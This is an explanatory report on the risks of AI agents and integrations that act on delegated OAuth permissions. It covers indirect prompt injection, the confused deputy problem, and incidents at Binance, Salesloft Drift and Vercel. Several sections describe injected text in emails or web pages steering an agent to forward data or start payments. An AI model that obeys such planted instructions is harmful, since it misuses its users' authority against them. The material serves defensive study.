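# Security risks of AI agents and tool integrations acting on delegated permissions

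## What it means for software to act on delegated permission

People and organisations routinely give software delegated permission, which is the authority to act for them. A calendar app reads a mailbox to find meeting invitations, an accounting service pulls transactions from a bank, and an AI agent (a language model that plans and takes actions through tools) answers customers' email or updates their records. A tool is a function the agent can call, for example to send an email or run a command. An integration is any software link that lets one system use delegated permission to act in another.

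When software acts on delegated permission, the service receiving a request can check whether the software's permission is valid, but it usually cannot check whether the person who granted that permission wants this particular request. An attacker who steals the permission, or gains influence over the software that holds it, can therefore read mail, copy a database or publish code without breaking into the service.

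Organisations have many delegated permissions to keep track of. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity systems for AI agents, cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies (the accounts of programs, services and agents), which found 144 non-human identities for every human one. It also cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. An API key is a fixed secret string that a program sends with each request, so the service receiving it can't tell apart two agents that share a key.

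### One OAuth grant, from consent to revocation

The usual way to delegate access to an online account is OAuth 2.0, a standard published in October 2012. Without it, an app that wanted someone's data asked for their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The app had to store the password, typically in clear text, and the account owner could not limit what the app reached or for how long. The owner could revoke one app's access only by changing the password, which cut off all the other apps too. A break-in at any one app exposed the password and everything it protected. OAuth replaces the password with a token, a digital credential that lets an app use someone's account without knowing their password.

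A hypothetical app collects invoices from a user's Gmail mailbox. Its developer registers it with Google and receives a client ID, which identifies the app, and a client secret, which serves as the app's password. When a user connects a mailbox, the app sends the user's browser to a Google page and specifies the scope it needs, which is the list of actions a token allows. One Gmail scope lets an app "View your email messages and settings", another lets it "Send email on your behalf", and the broadest lets it read, compose, send and permanently delete all of the account's mail. The invoice app needs only the read-only scope, but even that lets it read the entire mailbox, because Google offers no scope for invoices alone.

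The user logs in on Google's page, so the app never sees the password, and then chooses on a consent screen whether to grant the access the app requests. If the user agrees, Google sends the browser back to the app with an authorization code. The app sends Google the code and its client secret, and receives an access token and a refresh token.

The app sends an access token with every request to Gmail. The token has a particular scope and an often short lifetime. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion standard on token use that shares its main title with Hardt's, includes a sample token that lasts one hour. The app stores the refresh token and never sends it to Gmail. When the access token expires, the app sends the refresh token to Google's authorization server, which issues a new access token. The user takes no part in this, so one click on a consent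 screen can give an app access for as long as the refresh token works.

Whoever holds the access token can act as the app. OAuth's ordinary tokens are bearer tokens, which Jones and Hardt define as tokens that "any party in possession" can use in every way that any other holder could. Gmail checks that the token is genuine and current and that its scope covers the request, but it does not require proof of which computer or company sent the request. Google checks the user's password and any second login factor before it issues the token, so they do not stop a thief who later obtains it.

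A stolen token is not always enough to gain access. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) recommends access tokens that work only together with a cryptographic key that the app holds. Refresh tokens have some protection already. Where an app can keep a client secret, the authorization server must refuse the app's refresh token from anybody else. How much this helps depends on where the vendor stores the secret, because a thief who copies refresh tokens from the vendor's server may well find the client secret there too. Lodderstedt and colleagues call refresh tokens an attractive target, since each one represents the full access that the user granted to the app.

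Apps that cannot store a secret securely, such as those that run on the user's own device, need another safeguard. One option, which can reveal theft, is for the authorization server to issue a new refresh token at each renewal and cancel the old one. If a thief and the real app both hold a copy of the same token, one of them will eventually present it after it has been cancelled. The server cannot tell which of the two is the thief, so it also cancels the live token, and the user has to consent again.

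Revocation means cancelling a token or permission so that it stops working. The user can withdraw the grant, the app can give up its tokens, or the authorization server can cancel them when it detects signs of an attack. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires authorization servers that implement it to support revocation of refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens. Some access tokens are references that the service looks up with the authorization server at every request, so a revoked one fails at the next lookup. Others carry their own scope and expiry date, so the service needs no lookup, and the token can keep working until it expires even if the refresh token has been revoked. A thief with a one-hour token of this kind could have up to an hour left to use it. Changing the password may not help either, because the 2025 guidance by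 Lodderstedt and colleagues allows servers to revoke refresh tokens when a password changes but does not require it.

### Instructions and data in one context

An ordinary app with a read-only token follows the steps its programmers wrote, whereas an AI agent chooses its next step while it runs, and any text it has just read can affect what it chooses.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe the process with a cooking assistant. A user asks it to find a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients. The agent searches a recipe database, asks the user to pick from the results, compares the ingredient list with the pantry and orders what is missing. Each round consists of an action, such as a tool call, and an observation, which is whatever comes back. The action at step $t$ is a sample from the language model $f$:

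$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $p$ is the user's request, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the record of all actions and observations so far, and $M_t$ is the agent's memory, which includes the operator's standing instructions and notes from earlier sessions.

The model receives all of this as one context, including the user's request and a recipe page that a stranger wrote. A developer can label the page as data, but the label is only more text for the model to process. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current defences all try to impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the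 command and the text to the database separately. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that prompt injection may never have so complete a fix.

Indirect prompt injection exploits the shared context. The attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early paper on the attack, demonstrates it against a search application built on GPT-4. A prompt in the middle of a full Wikipedia article led the application to run a search, which returned a second prompt with further instructions. Another demonstration, against a model that accepts images, put the instructions in a picture.

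Not every instruction from a stranger is an attack. A recipe that tells the agent to bake at 350°F comes from an outside source, just like an email that tells it to send away all the customer data, and an agent that ignored both would be a poor cook. Siu and colleagues therefore require two conditions together. The instruction that the agent followed must come from a source outside the set of authenticated ones, and the resulting action must fail to serve the user's objective $o_0$:

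$$\exists s \in \mathbf{s}_x : s \notin S_{auth,t} \quad \text{and} \quad H_a(a_t, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0) = 0$$

The set $\mathbf{s}_x$ contains the sources of the input $x$ that served as the instruction. $H_a$ is an ideal judge that returns 1 if the action serves the objective and 0 otherwise. No such judge exists, so real systems approximate it with formal rules or a second language model.

An example from Siu and colleagues shows a weakness in the definition. A recipe page contains a line telling the agent which stored payment card to use, and the agent uses that card. Siu and colleagues count this as a security violation because only the user should choose the card. But paying for the ingredients serves the shopping task, so $H_a$ equals 1, and by the definition above no injection took place. The definition can therefore miss attacks whose instructions stay close to the user's task.

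### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. To collect usage statistics, the staff gave the compiler permission to write files in its own system directory, which also held the billing file. One customer gave the billing file's name for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the company's billing information.

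Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The part of the compiler that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission. Extra checks did not solve the problem. A ban on the whole directory would have blocked legitimate requests from people with access to it, and a ban on the billing file would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the staff who installed it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for each file.

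Siu and colleagues turn the idea into a formal condition for agents. Let $R$ be the set of permitted accesses. An agent that accesses a resource for a user is a confused deputy when

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R$$

The condition is that the user may not access the resource, but the agent may. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks a company's agent to show all salaries. The agent has access to the database for administrative work, and if it answers, the employee is in effect using that access. The Tymshare compiler meets the same condition, with the billing file as the resource.

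This formal version requires the person giving the command to be an authenticated user. The sender of a hostile email is not one, so Siu and colleagues treat indirect prompt injection as a separate category. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, classes it as a variant of the confused deputy because the agent acts on an outsider's text with the user's authority. The NCSC also uses the wider definition, describing a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The disagreement is mostly about terminology. The narrow definition fits an insider who persuades an internal agent to open records, but the wider one is needed to cover attackers who have no account with the victim.

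### How a read-only limit gets lost

Surapani and colleagues work through a hypothetical case in which an agent starts with permission to read and ends by making a payment or sending data out. The case involves an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and hands parts of it to other agents.

1. A user authorises the orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains untrusted text.
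3. The text asks for a side effect, such as forwarding data or starting a payment.
4. The orchestrator hands the request to a finance sub-agent and does not pass on the read-only limit.
5. The tool that the sub-agent calls receives a valid credential and carries out the action.
6. The service at the end of the chain authenticates the caller, but cannot tell that a stranger's message caused the request.

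The limit disappears at step 4, where the connection between the user's narrow grant and the finance sub-agent's broad one is lost. Until then the orchestrator has only read mail, including mail from strangers, which is part of its job because invoices come from outside. The sub-agent presumably has wider permission for good reason, since somebody set it up to make payments. If it had received a credential no wider than the user's grant, step 5 would have failed. Otsuka and colleagues give the general rule that every hand-off must narrow the set of permitted actions and never widen it. They add that no deployed standard lets anyone verify a chain of several hand-offs.

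A single agent can go wrong in much the same way. Suppose it holds both the read-only scope and the scope for sending mail, because its user sometimes wants it to reply to suppliers. Its scopes then allow it to forward every invoice to a stranger. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as email.send does not specify the task, the recipient or what the message may include. The user's request, "summarise the invoices", implies those limits, but it is a sentence in the agent's context that no server enforces.

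The attack can fail, because the model may ignore the text at step 3. Surapani and colleagues accept that training models to give some instructions priority over others reduces how often they propose unauthorised actions. But they object that this training doesn't guarantee compliance, whereas a check outside the model could refuse the call whatever the model produced.

### Stealing, steering and replacing

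An attacker can misuse delegated permission by stealing the credential, steering the agent, or replacing the integration's code. The invoice app from earlier is vulnerable to all three if its developer builds it around an AI agent.

An attacker can steal the credential by copying a token, perhaps from the vendor's server or a developer's laptop, and then send requests from somewhere else. The app keeps working and its user sees nothing unusual. The attacker can do whatever the scope allows, at any speed and in any order, without having to manipulate a model. Tokens tied to a cryptographic key would prevent this as long as the attacker doesn't also get the key. Revoking the token ends the attacker's access, subject to the delay described above.

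An attacker can steer an agent without stealing its token, by putting text where the agent will read it. If the agent reads email, the attacker only has to send one message. The agent's requests still come from the usual machine with the right token and key, so tying tokens to keys doesn't prevent this. Revoking the agent's access stops it, along with all of its legitimate work, but the hostile message stays in the mailbox and can steer the agent again once the user reconnects it. The attacker can't be sure of success, because the model may not comply.

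An attacker can take over a trusted integration by replacing its code, for instance through an update. The altered version can use the permissions that users granted to the original, without anyone seeing a new consent screen. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that key-bound tokens don't protect against corrupted client software, because an attacker inside the app can reach both the token and the key. An agent's capabilities can also change without new code on the user's side. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email or payments, or an outside tool provider that rewrites the descriptions of its tools. They recommend asking for approval again in such cases. The compiler at Tymshare failed in a similar way when a new permission made old, correct code dangerous.

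Attackers can combine these methods. Altered code can steal every token on the machine where it runs, and a stolen publishing token lets an attacker replace the code of the next integration. Establishing which came first in an incident still matters, because a company that revokes its tokens but leaves the altered code in place will lose the new tokens too.

Several kinds of software hold these permissions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. An extension is an add-on that runs inside another program, such as a code editor, and often shares that program's access. A build pipeline automatically tests, builds and publishes software, usually with stored credentials. A connector is a ready-made integration between online services, which people can often set up without writing code. A botnet, the older model of large-scale compromise,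 is a group of machines controlled by one attacker, who needs malicious software on each of them. An attacker with a stolen token can work without any malicious software on the victim's machines.

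## The Binance theft: an internal AI tool used against its owner

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, in just under four hours. They got to the money through three engineers' computers, a stolen deployment token and one of Binance's internal AI tools. Much of the commentary since has focused on the AI tool, although very little is public about what it did.

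Nearly everything known about the intrusion comes from Binance. The company published a first statement, *Security Incident Update*, on 30 October, and a much longer incident report on X on 3 November. Muncaster (2026) gives the fullest retelling of that report in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* that Binance has hired a security company to check its findings. Parts of the account may therefore change.

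### Two infected computers

Binance identifies the engineers only by letter. Engineer A deployed and ran software for the team that looks after the exchange's wallets, and Engineer C wrote software for the same team. Engineer B was a software engineer whose job title was unrelated to wallets.

In June, Engineer A clicked a malicious search ad and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs. According to Greig, the engineer was trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance's security team noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed all the related credentials. That was the right response, and it should have made any password or token stolen in June useless. But the attackers had already learned what Engineer A did and who else worked on the wallets.

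The second infection came in September. Someone posing as a project director used a legitimate recruitment platform to contact Engineer B, who was looking for a new job. The engineer spoke to a supposed HR representative, who shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to build trust. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) also mentions a video call with the supposed chief executive of the nonexistent company. Near the end of the second interview, the interviewers told Engineer B to download a coding assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that ran during setup.

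The malware replaced part of a legitimate development tool and connected the computer to a command and control server, which attackers use to direct compromised machines. Binance describes it as "zero-day" malware, meaning security products did not yet recognise it, and the protection software on Engineer B's computer raised no alarm. The attackers also removed traces of how they had got in.

Such an infection can also go unnoticed because the employee has a personal reason to keep quiet, according to Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore. Segal explained in an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that reporting the suspicious download means admitting to interviewing for another job on a company laptop. Segal had no information on whether this happened at Binance, and recommended that companies promise in advance not to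 punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

### What is public about the AI tool

On 20 October, the attackers used Engineer B's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of Engineer A's and Engineer C's machines. Engineer A's machine was presumably the replacement for the one infected in June. The attackers found a token there that let its holder deploy containers, which are software packages that run in their own compartments on a company's servers.

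The attackers reached Binance's internal AI tool through Engineer B's computer, and the tool played some part in the compromise of two further computers. Its exact role is not public. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, and Muncaster reports that the company has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. Binance's statement of 30 October mentioned only a DevOps engineer's laptop and a service container, not an AI tool.

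Muncaster, Greig and Constantin each describe the tool's part in the attack in about a sentence. None of them names the tool or the model behind it, or says whether it was an AI agent that could run commands, an assistant that answered questions, or something else. They also don't report which credentials it held, which machines it could reach, whether a person had to approve its actions, or what the attackers did with it.

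These gaps make it impossible to tell which of the methods described earlier the attacker used. "Compromised" could mean that someone in control of Engineer B's computer gave the tool instructions in Engineer B's name, copied a credential out of it, or altered its code so that it infected other users. Each would require a different fix. It is also unclear whether the tool was a confused deputy, because that depends on whether it could reach the two wallet engineers' computers when Engineer B could not.

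Binance rebuilt or replaced all the systems on the attackers' path, so the new access controls may be a response to a specific flaw or only a precaution. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) reports that Yi He, Binance's co-CEO, later said, on 28 November, that the company had loosened some permissions while adopting AI that year and would now limit employees to the information their jobs require. This admission is about what staff could see, so it makes an over-permissioned AI tool more believable but isn't evidence of one.

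### Four hours on 29 October

Between 17:15 and 19:56 on 29 October, the attackers logged on to Engineer C's computer, used the credentials stolen from Engineer A to deploy a container, and started a malicious script. The script targeted Binance's wallet-signing service. A cryptocurrency transfer is valid only if it is signed with the wallet's private key, a secret number, and an exchange that makes thousands of payments a day uses software to sign them.

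Binance found no evidence that any private key had leaked. The attackers seem to have submitted their own transactions to the signing service, which signed them. That makes the theft a misuse of delegated permission even without the AI tool. Binance had authorized the service to move its money, and the attackers only needed to send requests from somewhere the service would accept them. The service's checks on those requests are not public.

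The first transfers left at 20:05 UTC. By 20:09, five hot wallets (wallets connected to the internet so that the exchange can pay customers quickly) had sent 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, to an address the attackers controlled. Other hot wallets sent about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP, two more cryptocurrencies. Greig values the first transactions at almost $400 million.

An internal alert about large transfers then prompted Binance to investigate. This alert is the first sign of the October intrusion that Binance is known to have noticed. The infected laptop, the use of the AI tool and the new container had apparently raised no alarm that anyone acted on. By then, the attackers had controlled the wallet engineers' computers for nine days. Their dwell time, the time from first access to discovery, was about four to eight weeks if counted from Engineer B's infection, which the published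 accounts date only to the month.

The theft continued after the alert. According to Greig, $1.4 billion in bitcoin left after the investigation had begun, and 50 further transactions by other mechanisms helped bring the total to $6.34 billion. If that order of events is right, more than 90% of the loss came after the alert. The last unauthorised transfer was at 23:56 UTC, 3 hours and 51 minutes after the first, so the losses averaged about $27 million a minute.

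Binance suspended withdrawals, but this could not stop all of the transfers, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026; the sum is in Singapore dollars). The company also had to remove permissions that the attackers had obtained, and because it had no ready procedure for this, staff had to work one out during the attack. AsiaOne describes the 50 transactions as signing transactions that the attackers used to manipulate the account. It isn't clear exactly what authority these gave the attackers, but it still worked after Binance suspended withdrawals.

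Binance later cancelled the affected engineers' credentials and tokens, replaced their computers, and rebuilt the wallet system along with the AI tool.

Estimates of the total stolen differ slightly. TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, followed $6.36 billion across 10 blockchains, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026). By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of Binance's own figure, which left roughly $3.5 billion out of reach. Greig cites estimates from Elliptic and other tracing firms that the thieves made about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, switching to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Binance promised to cover all customer losses. By 31 October it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion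 Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

### The attribution to North Korea

The FBI and other US agencies blamed the theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean state-sponsored group that has spent years attacking cryptocurrency companies. North Korea denied it through Kim Yo Jong, a senior official and the sister of the country's leader, who on 2 November called the accusation an "absurd" attempt to damage North Korea's image and said its government opposes all malicious acts in cyberspace.

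The methods fit the FBI's attribution. Greig compares them with dozens of attacks by North Korean hackers over the past five years, many of which also began with fake interviews or infected laptops. Binance said it had already stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, some using the same lures. But resemblance alone is fairly weak evidence, because the fake job interview is now a well-known technique that other criminals could copy.

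Security experts also believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research and deceive their targets, as Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*. This is separate from the use of Binance's own tool. The attackers may have used AI to find Engineer B or write the messages, but the published accounts of Binance's report don't establish that they did.

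### Did the AI tool matter?

Segal argues that the new element in this attack was the victim's AI, and that any AI the attackers had was irrelevant. Segal lists the other elements as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. All of these are familiar. "None of it required a model", Segal told The Jerusalem Post. Segal also calls this the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

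Some of the coverage goes well beyond this. Constantin's report on the fake interview opens with the claim that the attackers used the AI tool to take control of Binance's wallets. But according to the timeline later in the article, the tool helped them get into two developers' systems, and they attacked the signing service nine days later with stolen credentials. Segal described the tool only as part of how the attackers reached two more computers.

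The opposing view is that stolen laptops and credentials would have been enough. This seems right for the last stage of the attack. Once the attackers had Engineer A's token and Engineer C's computer, they didn't need AI to deploy a container and run a script. A narrower deployment permission, or a signing service that refused such large and unusual transfers, could have stopped them at that stage regardless of how they had reached it. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra also focused on the laptops when speaking to Muncaster, and called for tighter control over what employees can download and run on them.

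It is harder to be sure whether the attackers needed the tool to get from Engineer B's computer to the other two. They had been on Engineer B's machine since September, and the first known compromise of a wallet engineer after that came on 20 October, with the tool's help. They might have had no other way across, or they might equally have spent the time watching and planning, then picked the tool because it was convenient. Hackers moved between computers on company networks long before companies had AI tools, so another route may well have existed.

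Binance could probably settle the question by disclosing whether Engineer B's own account had access to the two wallet engineers' computers. If it did, the tool saved the attackers some effort. If the account had no such access, the tool's permissions were among the causes of the theft, because they gave the attackers access that a stolen laptop alone would not have provided.

On the current evidence, Segal is probably right that the AI tool was the new element in the theft, but the attackers may not have needed it. Segal's main practical advice is to run unvetted code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. That advice also has little to do with AI. If Engineer B had opened the assignment on a virtual machine with no access to Binance's systems, the attackers would have had to find another way to reach the AI tool.

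## Stolen app authorisations: Salesloft Drift and Vercel

The attackers at Binance spent months on one company. An attacker who breaks into a software supplier can reach many companies at once, because a supplier whose product connects to its customers' accounts usually keeps a token for each account. The customers can't see how the supplier stores these tokens, and their own security doesn't protect tokens the supplier holds. An attacker who copies the tokens can replay them, which means sending them from another computer as if the requests came from the supplier's app.

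In August 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens from Drift, a chatbot for sales teams, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of companies around the world. In early 2026, an attacker used a token stolen from Context.ai, a small AI company, to get into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for software developers.

### How the attacker got Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. It belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, the online service where they keep records of clients, sales and support requests. Some had also connected Drift to their email.

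Salesloft hired the security company Mandiant to investigate, and posted the findings in the Clari/Salesloft *Trust Center*, the combined company's security page. Mandiant dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March 2025, more than four months before the first known theft from a customer. Between March and June, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where the company kept source code. They downloaded the contents of several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows (automated jobs). They also used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens to search for secrets. Later they got into Drift's cloud systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

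CyberScoop, a security news site, pointed out in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or how they moved from there to AWS. The secrets the attacker found through GitHub could have included a key to the AWS systems, but Mandiant doesn't make that connection in its published summary.

### What the attacker took from customers

Google's threat researchers reported that the thefts from Salesforce began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The attacker ran queries to count customers' records of accounts, sales opportunities, users and cases (support tickets), and exported large volumes of data. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

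Larsen and colleagues think the attacker mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for AWS access keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse data. Support tickets can contain such credentials because customers sometimes paste a key or a log file into one when they need help with a fault. A key found this way could give access to the systems of a company that had never used Drift.

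The most detailed account from a victim comes from Cloudflare (2025), which provides security and network services to websites. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and listed the types of data in it. Over the next two days, they studied how the support team handled cases and looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow. They did nothing for almost 48 hours, then came back on 16 August and counted the cases. On 17 August, they switched to a different server and copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. They deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished, but Cloudflare could still reconstruct the theft from other logs.

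Cloudflare searched the stolen text for its own credentials and found 104 API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. The attacker also seems to have been testing credentials from other sources. On 9 August, three days before the first login, they tried a token that Cloudflare had issued to one of its customers, but it was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from, but suggests that the attacker might have found it in another Drift user's data.

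### Mass revocation

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the Drift application's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. In its notice to customers that day, Salesloft said only that it had "detected a security issue in the Drift application", and it has not published what signal it noticed. The attacker's dwell time was about five months, counted from 22 March.

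Mass revocation has the advantage of not depending on hundreds of customers to notice the problem and respond. Cloudflare's tokens stopped working on 20 August, three days before Salesforce and Salesloft told it that the breach affected it. But this was too late to protect Cloudflare's support cases, which the attacker had already taken by 17 August.

Salesloft initially told customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that the issue did not affect them. But on 28 August, Google's researchers confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts (Google's email and document accounts for organisations). Google then revoked those tokens and disabled the integration. Larsen and colleagues now advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it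 as potentially compromised.

Salesloft invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens by replacing the client keys that identified Drift to other services. Some connections used API keys instead, which Salesloft could not cancel centrally, so customers had to revoke those keys themselves at each outside service.

The advice to reconnect was another weakness. In a notice on 20 August, Salesloft asked administrators to reauthorise the Salesforce connection, which gave Drift new tokens. But Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. What the attacker could still do in those two weeks isn't public. If they could still get into the AWS systems, they might have copied the new tokens too. Salesforce reduced this risk by disabling its Drift integration in the meantime. Drift came back online on 16 September, and Salesloft gradually restored its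 connections to other services after that.

### From Context.ai to Vercel

Vercel's breach began at Context.ai, a company Vercel had never hired. In June 2025, Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose AI agents helped people make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai adds that Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant this broad access to the company's Google Workspace.

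Security researchers trace the attack to 17 February 2026, when malware that steals saved passwords and tokens reportedly infected a Context.ai employee's device. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* cites the security company Hudson Rock, which says its logs show the employee searching for cheats for the game Roblox. Game cheat downloads often contain malware.

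In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS systems. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down both the AWS environment and the consumer product. In April, partly from information Vercel provided, it learned that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to consumer users.

Shutting down the servers would not by itself have cancelled the tokens at Google. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. If Context.ai had done the same with its consumer tokens in March, it might have protected Vercel, but it could also have been too late. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) dates the attacker's first use of the token to the same month, and the exact day is not public.

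The attacker used the access from Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, according to Vercel's bulletin (2026). This let them into the employee's Vercel account and then into one of Vercel's internal environments. Vercel has not disclosed how the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account. Trend Micro suggests they could have used single sign-on (one login that opens several services), credentials found in the employee's email or documents, or another connected tool.

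Inside Vercel, the attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, settings that a program reads when it runs. Developers often use them to store database passwords, API keys and signing keys. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading its value afterwards, but this option was off by default. The attacker obtained variables that were not marked as sensitive, and Vercel wrote in an early statement quoted by The Record that it had no evidence of access to those that were.

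Trend Micro describes the unmarked variables as unencrypted in storage. This conflicts with Vercel's account and with a statement by Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, which Trend Micro also reports. Vercel is more likely to be right, since it knows its own systems and says that the attacker decrypted the values. It made little difference to customers, because encryption in storage protects against someone who steals a disk, and this attacker had enough access to get the values in readable form.

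Vercel first reported a "limited subset" of affected customers and later found a small number of additional accounts, but CyberScoop noted that the company had not given a figure. Trend Micro estimates that a typical Vercel project has 10 to 30 environment variables, so even a few accounts could expose many credentials. Vercel also maintains Next.js, a popular tool for building web applications, and a tampered version could have spread the attack much further. Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft and other companies to check the packages it publishes, and they found no sign of tampering.

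Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April, 61 days after the reported infection at Context.ai, but hasn't said how it discovered the intrusion. The same day, someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have Vercel's data. The hacker demanded a $2 million ransom, ShinyHunters denied involvement, and Google's Austin Larsen called the seller "likely an imposter", according to CyberScoop.

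There may have been an earlier warning. Trend Micro describes a post by a Vercel customer, Andrey Zagoruiko, who said that OpenAI had sent an alert about a leaked API key on 10 April, and that the key had never existed anywhere except on Vercel. This is one person's report, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew about the breach at the time. If it is accurate, OpenAI's leak detection detected a stolen credential nine days before Vercel told its customers to replace theirs.

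There is also little public information about how Vercel shut the attacker out. The theft might have affected hundreds of users, so Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's Google app to let other organisations check whether their employees had authorised it. It told customers to replace any exposed credentials and warned that deleting a Vercel project would not be enough because the stolen keys could still open other systems. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026, after completing its remediation work.

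### Why multi-factor authentication did not help

Konthalapally writes in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* that the stolen Drift tokens bypassed multi-factor authentication completely. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, but replaying a token involves no login. Drift needed access to Salesforce even when no employee was there to enter a code. A company could therefore have required a second factor from every employee and still had its support tickets stolen. Trend Micro adds that companies rarely review an app's permissions after approving it.

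In the Vercel case, a second factor on the employee's Google login would not have stopped anyone from using a token that Google had already issued to Context.ai. But this explains only part of the attack, because the attacker also got into the employee's Vercel account. Without knowing how, we can't tell whether a second factor protected that account or whether control of the Google account was enough to get around it. Vercel's bulletin recommends that customers turn on multi-factor authentication, which is sensible but would not have blocked the route through Context.ai.

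Checking every request can stop an attacker when a check at login does not. Okta, which sells login and identity software, was also a Drift customer, and the attacker tried to access Okta's Salesforce account with a stolen Drift token. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attempts failed because Okta accepted connections to Salesforce only from approved network addresses. Drift's legitimate traffic came from a known set of addresses, and the attacker connected from elsewhere.

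Other Drift customers could have set up the same restriction, since Salesforce supports it and the list of Drift's addresses was available before the attack. Okta admits that the configuration took significant effort and that many online services don't offer the feature. The block worked without anyone noticing the attack, and Okta found the failed attempts when it searched its logs after learning that Drift had been compromised.

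### Failures of delegation

Neither attacker had to fool an AI model, though Drift and Context.ai both sold AI agents and much of the coverage presented the breaches as AI incidents. A model immune to hidden instructions would have made no difference in either case. The Drift attacker queried Salesforce directly, without using the chatbot. The Context.ai attacker took a token that a user had granted so that AI agents could act on the user's behalf, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the attacker used the agents themselves.

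A similar attack began in late October 2025, when attackers compromised Gainsight, which companies use to manage customer relationships, and replayed its tokens against Salesforce accounts. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) compares the two attacks and refers to tokens for more than 200 organisations, versus more than 700 for Drift. Okta was also a Gainsight customer, and its restrictions protected it again.

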